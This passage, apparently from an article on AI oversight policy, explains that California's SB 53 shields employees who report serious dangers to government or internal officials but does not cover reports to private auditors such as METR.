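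Auditors would still need employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list private auditors as recipients, so an employee who took the same warning to METR would have to rely on another law or the company's goodwill for protection.
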